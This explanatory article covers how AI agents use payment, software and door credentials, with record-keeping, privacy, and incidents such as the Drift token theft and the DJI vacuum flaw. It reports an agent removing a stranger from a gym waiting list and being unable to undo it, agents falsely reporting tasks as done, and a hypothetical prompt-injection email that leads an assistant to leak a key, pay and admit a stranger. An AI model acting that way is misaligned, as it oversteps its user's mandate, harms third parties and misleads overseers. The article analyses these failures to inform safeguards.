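3. The system creates an Intent ID, which is a unique reference number, and a Proof of Intent Token, which represents the main limits.
4. The agent uses that token to obtain a payment credential restricted to the approved purchase, and pays with it in place of the card number.
5. The companies involved can use the Intent ID and the token to check the purchase against her approval, and again if she disputes it.

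The instructions can specify more than a price and a shop. etailment's *American Express* (2026) reports that a customer can tell the agent to buy a product when it is back in stock, or to buy travel insurance only after booking the flights. One approval can also cover shoes from one shop and socks from another.

Hannah Bozian, a vice-president at American Express, gives the example of a customer who wants white Nike shoes in size 9 and an agent that sends the order to Adidas. Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) reports that the system would block that order. In a dispute, the two identifiers would show what the customer authorised, when, and through which assistant. American Express told reporters that it had not yet seen a rise in disputes from agent purchases.

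The framework allows any party to capture the instructions, including the company that runs the agent. If a customer asks for white shoes, but the agent's summary on the approval screen leaves out "white" and she doesn't notice, the record will show that she approved shoes of any colour. The Proof of Intent Token could mislead in the same way, because it carries only high-level limits.

A record of intent also has to be compared with a record of the goods. American Express has a separate service for this, Cart Context, which lets developers share a cart's contents before or after a purchase. When the company announced its developer kit in April, it listed dispute investigations among Cart Context's uses. But Intent Intelligence had no live integrations when the framework came out, so no customer had yet relied on such a record.

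### What Visa requires agent companies to keep

Visa's rules impose similar duties. According to Goodwin, a company that lets people buy through agents must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the new framework to 18 April.

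TinyFish gives a more detailed account of the duties on these companies:

- They need the cardholder's consent before creating a payment token, and must verify her identity before storing her card details.
- They must keep their agreement with her for as long as the relationship lasts.
- The agent may use only criteria that she has defined, and the company must tell her when her instructions expire.
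- They must keep each order confirmation for at least 120 days, with the goods, the total price, the currency and the merchant's contact details.

This is a vendor's paraphrase, so companies that must comply should check Visa's own wording. If the paraphrase is right, 120 days is rather short for subscriptions, because a customer who discovers an unwanted yearly plan when it renews may find that the agent's company has already deleted the original confirmation.

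FBT Gibbons' *The payment infrastructure layer*, an article the law firm prepared with the help of generative AI, says that Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents. Mastercard sets its requirements for them through products such as Agent Pay.

According to Visa's developer site, the user authenticates by approving her instruction with a passkey on her own device, and the agent's company registers the instruction through an API. Visa has used passkeys in real purchases. In July it announced agent purchases in Europe and said each was linked to a verified user and her explicit instruction. TinyFish counts more than 30 card issuers and four merchants in that programme.

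The rules on disputes are less developed than the rules on records. TinyFish's *Four stories about the same purchase* reports that Visa's and Mastercard's public dispute guides have no category for agents and no field for the contents of a mandate. It adds that the guides don't specify which records from an agent's company go into a chargeback file, or how much weight a bank should give them against the customer's word. Visa has been developing dispute rules for agents, partly because banks worry about customers who say the agent misunderstood them, according to PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*.

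Visa's approach also creates a conflict of interest, because the agent's company must keep the record that may show its own agent made the mistake. The company could remove or alter an incriminating entry, and the customer would have no way of knowing.

### Who writes the log

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, which in turn depends on all the earlier ones:

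*h*<sub>n</sub> = H(*e*<sub>n</sub>, *h*<sub>n−1</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>n</sub> is the new entry, *h*<sub>n−1</sub> is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Suppose the third entry in the office's log is "2:50 p.m., server room unlocked", and someone changes "server room" to "store room". The third hash then comes out differently and no longer matches the one that went into the fourth entry.

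Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and hide the change by recalculating every later hash. To guard against this, the log's owner can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, which doesn't need to see the entries. If the owner sends it every hour, they can still rewrite up to an hour of entries before the next hash goes out. The method also can't show that an entry is missing because nobody made it, or that an entry was false when it was written.

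A log written by the agent is weak evidence, because an agent may report a task as finished when it isn't, as Google warns about its own browsing agent. If a hostile page has misled the agent, the log may repeat the page's false account. The party that checked the request can keep a more reliable record, because it has the exact request and its own decision. For example, a wallet that refused a $135 payment can record the refusal even if the agent reports that the payment went through.

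*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to groups of agents that control devices. The agents never hold the device credentials. Every message and command goes through a background program at each site. The program checks the permission and writes a journal entry before it sends a command to the device, so the record doesn't depend on the agents' own reports.

The journal also records what each agent read, which payment records usually lack. When an agent turns out to have used bad data, the system can trace which other agents received it. But the program can record only what it delivered to an agent, not what influenced the agent's decision. Unless the agent declares which inputs it used, the journal counts every input as a possible influence. If an assistant received 20 emails, one of them hostile, the journal would list all 20 as possible influences.

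In one test, a corrupted schedule entry misled a home assistant that controlled a desk lamp. A median of seven faulty lamp commands went through before a late alert came. Airlock then traced how the corruption had spread and blocked the remaining faulty commands. A lamp is an easy test because it is either on or off and a wrong command does almost no harm. The researchers also assume that the journal program is trustworthy and that a misbehaving agent doesn't adapt to evade it.

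The program writes the entry before the lamp responds, so the entry proves that the program approved a command but not that the light came on. A person can also use the wall switch, which leaves no entry. Someone has to compare the journal with the lamp's reports to learn what happened in the room.

The party that checks a request may have a reason to misstate the record. In AP2, the merchant checks the list of goods, but it also profits from sales that should fail that check. Records are most convincing when two parties that would gain from disagreeing keep separate records that match.

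### What a door log leaves out

Suppose the courier comes at 2:31 p.m. and the access control system records the visit:

- 2:31: one-time code accepted, front door
- 2:31: receptionist's badge accepted, lock released
- 2:32: door opened and closed

Like the permission behind it, this log can't show who used the code or how many people came in. It probably doesn't show when the courier left, because people can usually leave without using a badge.

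The log also doesn't record why the door opened. The reason is in the manager's request and the delivery company's email, which are stored in other systems. If the assistant uses the manager's login, the log may even be wrong about who decided to open the door. It will show that she unlocked it at 2:31, when she was in a meeting.

An office can fix part of this cheaply by giving the assistant its own identity and attaching one reference number to the manager's approval, the courier's permission and the door event, much as the Intent ID connects the stages of a purchase. The systems' clocks also have to agree. If the door's clock is four minutes slow, the records may show the lock opening before the manager approved the visit.

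The office needs the receptionist's memory or a camera to find out who came in. A camera can show that three people came in on one accepted code, but not why the assistant let them in. Robots are easier to identify than couriers if the credential is built into the machine, as it is on ANYmal, but the log shows only where the robot went, not who sent it there.

### What full records give away

The runner's card statement shows the shop and the amount. A complete record of her agent's work would also show what she asked for, the most she would have paid, the products it rejected and the messages it read. Someone who buys medicine or a pregnancy test may not want a bank to have that record. Door records show when each employee arrives and who visits the building, and the assistant's record may contain emails from people who never agreed to have them stored. Deleting records early protects the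 privacy of all these people, but it may destroy evidence needed in a dispute.

The payment companies' answer is selective disclosure, which lets each party see only part of a signed record. Documentation from OID4Pay, a small project that uses the same technique, describes hashed details that the holder can choose to reveal. It works roughly like this:

1. The software adds a random value to each detail, such as "maximum $120", and calculates a hash of the two together.
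2. The signer signs the list of hashes.
3. The holder later reveals one detail with its random value to a party that needs it.
4. That party recalculates the hash and checks that it is on the signed list.

The random value stops a shop from hashing every likely price until it finds the one that matches. The runner's agent could show Northside the list of acceptable shoes but not her maximum, and show the bank her maximum but not the list. According to an article on the FIDO Alliance's site, no single participant sees the full record with Verifiable Intent.

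Fourez's claim that trust and privacy "are not tradeoffs" may be nearly true for an ordinary purchase, since the shop and the bank each need only a few facts. In a dispute over whether the agent did what the runner wanted, someone has to see her instruction, the page and the cart together, which reveals most of the record. Fourez says the details would stay within the dispute process, but that depends on how companies behave, because a party that has seen a detail can keep a copy.

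The shop and the bank could also combine the parts of the record they each receive, because both need a common reference to the order. Selective disclosure hides nothing from the company that runs the agent if that company has already processed the request and the web pages. If the agent's software chooses what to disclose, it could leave out the detail that counts against it, so the rules have to state which details every party must receive.

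Selective disclosure helps much less with doors. One organisation usually runs the whole system, and its controller needs data on which door opened and when. Camera footage can't be split into signed fields. An office can instead limit who may read the logs, and delete footage after a few days unless someone has reported a problem. Deleting footage that soon works only if people notice problems quickly, but a laptop missing from a storeroom may go unnoticed for a month.

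## Whether failures are worse than those of software credentials

A person wrongly let into a building could steal a laptop or, worse, hurt someone. People therefore often assume that an agent with a door key or control of a machine is more dangerous than one with only a software credential, such as an API key. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, argues that once agents control physical systems, the software that manages their permissions becomes a safety system. For example, if an agent has permission to manage all the systems at a water treatment plant, an attacker who takes it over could raise the chlorine to toxic levels.

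Kolhe works for Okta, which sells such software, and the water plant is hypothetical. The most expensive real case in the article began with software credentials. In late August 2025, attackers got into the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover through a supplier and eventually reached its production systems. Kolhe writes that the factories stopped for five weeks, which cost £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 businesses in the supply chain. He doesn't mention any injuries or say that an AI agent was involved. Few intruders who physically enter a building could cause such a large financial loss.

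### How stolen tokens exposed hundreds of organisations

Software credentials can do damage on a large scale partly because one supplier may hold them for many customers. The sales software company Salesloft runs Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses connect to other services, such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift used OAuth tokens to reach those records, and in 2025 thieves stole the tokens:

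1. Between March and June, the thieves got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, where they downloaded content and added a guest user, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*.
2. They moved on to Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for its customers' connected services.
3. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, as Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe in Google's account of the attack.
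4. They searched that data for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure doesn't show how many suffered serious harm.

The thieves didn't have to deceive the chat agent, so this was an ordinary theft of bearer credentials. Strong passwords didn't protect customers, because Salesloft held the tokens. Customers could only limit what Drift was able to reach, but such limits did help contain the theft. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could not have used the tokens to read other accounts at the same companies, because nobody had connected those accounts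 to Drift.

Cloudflare was one of the victims. The thieves copied its data between 12 and 17 August, but Salesforce and Salesloft didn't notify it until 23 August, according to The Record. Cloudflare then searched the stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious use. The thieves had deleted their query jobs but not the logs, so investigators could reconstruct much of what happened.

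### Keys, cards and doors compared

The table compares typical failures in an office like the manager's. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| | API key | Payment card | Door credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest single loss | Whatever the key gives access to, often with no fixed maximum | The card's limit or balance | A person's life |
| Number of victims | One organisation, or hundreds if a supplier holds keys for all of them | Usually one cardholder, her bank and a shop | The people in one building |
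| Speed | Many requests a second, from anywhere | Seconds for a payment, longer for goods to arrive | Seconds, but an intruder has to be at the door |
| Detection | Often days or longer | Minutes with alerts, otherwise at the next statement | At once if someone is watching, otherwise when something is missing |
| Reversibility | The owner can replace the key but can't recall copied data | A bank or shop can often return the money | The lock closes again, but nobody can undo an injury |
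| Who is harmed | The key's owner and the people whose data it exposes | Mainly the parties to the sale | Anyone inside, including people who never chose to use an agent |

Losses from a payment card are easier to cap at a fixed sum than those from a software key or building access. A software key may also have a spending limit, but the damage depends more on the data and machines it gives access to. Opening a door to the wrong person usually leads to nothing worse than an awkward conversation, but in the worst case it leads to a death, which can't be measured in money.

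The number of victims can matter more than the harm to each. If 700 companies each spend $20,000 investigating a theft and replacing their credentials, the total is $14 million, even if the thieves never use what they took. An intruder in one office would struggle to cause a loss that large, although he could still hurt someone.

A thief with stolen software credentials can work on hundreds of accounts at the same time. Card payments are also fast, but the issuer sees each request and can decline it. Building-access failures spread slowly because an intruder can't be at two doors at once, though a single failure can still be over in seconds.

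Data theft is hard to notice because the original data stays where it was. A fraudulent card payment leaves a charge that the customer may notice. A receptionist could immediately notice an intruder at the front door, but probably not one who enters an empty storeroom.

Cards differ most from keys and doors in how easily people can reverse the harm. Payments made through x402 can be hard to recover, but banks and shops have an established process for returning card payments. No such process can retrieve a customer list that a thief has copied. Misused software credentials can therefore also cause permanent harm, which weakens the claim that physical access poses a unique kind of risk.

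Card losses fall mainly on the buyer and the companies involved in the sale. Failures involving software keys or building access can harm people who had no say in granting that access, such as a customer whose records leak or a colleague who meets an intruder in the corridor.

Payment cards rank as the least dangerous of the three, although they are real-world credentials. Software keys and building access are much closer to each other in how dangerous they are.

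### One false email

Suppose the office manager's assistant reads an email that claims to be from the stationery shop. It announces a new delivery partner and asks the office to send the partner the API key for the office's ordering account, pay the partner a $150 registration fee, and let the partner's driver in through the side door at 3 p.m. The partner doesn't exist, but the assistant follows all three instructions.

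A credential broker would stop this request because the assistant would never see the key and so couldn't send it. If the assistant holds the key and sends it, the manager can still cancel it, but this limits the damage only if she finds out early. A thief could copy several years of orders and delivery addresses within minutes, and cancelling the key wouldn't erase the copies. She can still cancel any false orders that the shop hasn't shipped.

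If the mandate names only the stationery shop, the credential provider should refuse a card payment to anyone else. If every payment needs the manager's approval, she might notice the unfamiliar payee on the trusted display. The issuer can also decline the charge. After the payment, she can ask for the money back, though her bank may treat any payment her own agent made as authorised.

If the assistant's permission covers only the front door, the door controller won't open the side door. If the receptionist must also present her badge, she has a chance to ask who the driver is. Once he is inside, software can do little beyond keeping the inner doors locked. The receptionist can ask him to leave and the police may recover a stolen laptop, but they can't undo an injury or make him forget what he read on a colleague's screen.

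Before the assistant acts, much the same safeguards work in all three cases. Separate software enforces a narrow permission, and a person checks unusual requests. The cases differ mostly in what the manager can do afterwards. She can often recover a payment days later, and she can stop further copying by cancelling a key, but a response to an intruder may come too late to prevent any of the harm.

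### One customer's token and thousands of robot vacuums

The comparison changes when software controls the door or machine over the internet. In February 2026, news outlets reported that software engineer Sammy Azdoufal had tried to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. An AI coding assistant helped him work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and he extracted the security token that proved he owned the vacuum.

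The servers accepted that token for other people's vacuums as well. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, Azdoufal gained access to nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and see maps of their owners' homes. Tom's Hardware reports that his app could also control the vacuums remotely. Reported counts range from just over 6,700 vacuums to more than 10,000 devices, a TechSpot figure that includes other DJI products.

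The servers checked that Azdoufal's token was genuine but not that it belonged to the vacuum he was asking about. Nobody had misled an agent. Okta identifies the flaw as broken object-level authorisation, which has topped a widely used list of API security risks since 2019. The company's brief recommends tying each credential to one device so that a stolen copy is useless, but that wouldn't have helped here because Azdoufal was using his own credential. Kolhe recommends that permissions to operate machines expire after 5 to 60 minutes, but a fresh token would also have worked on the other vacuums. The servers needed to compare each request with a record of who owned which device, a check Okta also recommends.

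DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the flaw itself in late January, before two researchers reported it, and that the flaw also affected some of its power stations. It attributes the activity it saw mainly to researchers' tests and says it found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. Outsiders can't easily check this because DJI runs the servers.

DJI fixed the problem with two automatic updates, on 8 and 10 February. This was much faster than repairing the Unsaflok hotel locks, which staff had to fix one by one. DJI could correct every device at once because it controls them centrally, but central control also means that one mistake can affect them all.

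If the devices had been door locks, one customer's token could have opened thousands of other people's front doors. The failure would have spread as far as a software failure and also given burglars a way into people's homes. But a burglar would have had to visit each house, so he could have entered only a few before the repair. Attacks on machines such as boilers don't have this limit, because an attacker who controls 7,000 of them can switch them all on from another country. Nassi and colleagues did this to one home's boiler with a calendar invitation.

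This makes the distinction between software and physical credentials less useful than it appears. An API key for a building's locks has the reach of a software credential and the consequences of a door key. Anyone who gives a key to an agent should ask what the key can operate and for how many people. The answer can be hard to find, and Azdoufal didn't know how far his token reached. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Thales in which only 34% of organisations knew where all their sensitive data was. An organisation that doesn't know this can't work out everything an agent's key might expose.

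### A stranger's place on a waiting list

The vacuum's owner stopped when he saw what his token could do, but an agent in Australia found a similar flaw and used it. ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that a man it called Andrew had asked his OpenClaw agent to book him into a gym class, and the agent reserved places months further ahead than the gym allowed.

Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to The Indian Express, the agent removed the person who was first, which moved him to third. The agent presented this as a test of whether the booking system checked who was cancelling a reservation. The system didn't, so the person lost their place. When Andrew told the agent to undo the change, it replied that it couldn't.

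The reports mention no stolen password or planted text. The agent was pursuing its own user's goal in a way he hadn't approved. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, calls this specification gaming, which means meeting the literal goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. The gym's software allowed it because, in the same kind of flaw as DJI's, it accepted a member's request without checking whose booking would change.

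An AI agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class and couldn't undo it, because the booking system let it remove other people but not add them back. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the member had to rejoin at the end of the list, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone explained why. The gym's staff might have been able to put the member back by hand if they had known. The harm was very small, but anyone who gives an agent the power to cancel something should check that the agent, or someone who can be reached, can also restore it.

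The safeguards for payments would have done little for this person. A spending cap wouldn't have stopped the agent, because removing someone from a list costs nothing. Purchase protection repays the customer who sent the agent, not a stranger who loses out. An approval step would have helped only if the screen showed that the action would cancel someone else's place and Andrew cared about that. The best protection would have been a check in the gym's system. On Andrew's side, a program outside the model could have limited the agent to his own bookings.

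ASD recommends that a person review an agent's actions, particularly those that may involve third-party services or other users. Unlike a price threshold, such a review would also cover actions that cost the user nothing.

The law may not help the stranger either. According to IBTimes UK, three Australian offences cover unauthorised changes to data, but each requires proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew had only asked for a better place on the list. No charges had been reported.

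The evidence for this case is thinner than the amount of coverage suggests. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but the coverage is based on Andrew's account and the messages he showed ABC News. ASD's notice also cites the ABC report and doesn't describe an investigation of its own. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, notes that many readers were sceptical because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products.

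Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told the magazine that the latest models from leading companies usually refuse to do such things. He has an interest in saying so, and "usually" allows for exceptions. According to the same article, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, in Meta's case during a test with a faulty set-up. A booking system should therefore not rely on visiting agents to behave well.

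### Why three cases can't settle the question

The three cases show how credentials can fail, but they don't provide a comparable incident rate for agents, because none of the reports gives the number of agents that hold keys, cards or door credentials, or the number of actions they complete without trouble. In two of the three cases, the failure wasn't caused by an agent's mistake. Thieves took Drift's tokens from Salesloft, and Azdoufal used an AI assistant only to help write his app.

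The missing rates matter because the total harm from a type of credential depends on two quantities:

expected harm = number of failures × average harm per failure

Suppose the average building-access failure does 100 times as much harm as the average software-credential failure but happens one-thousandth as often. Software-credential failures would then cause ten times as much harm overall. If building-access failures were instead one-tenth as common, they would cause ten times as much harm as software-credential failures. These figures are invented, and the published cases don't show which frequency is closer to the truth.

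More news reports alone won't fill this gap. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. The monitor can show which kinds of failure occur, but it leaves out uneventful bookings, and unusual stories are more likely to reach it than ordinary ones. If an agent lets in the wrong courier, who drops off his parcel and leaves, the mistake will probably never appear there. Building operators and card issuers could provide better figures by counting agents' actions separately from people's and recording how many went wrong.
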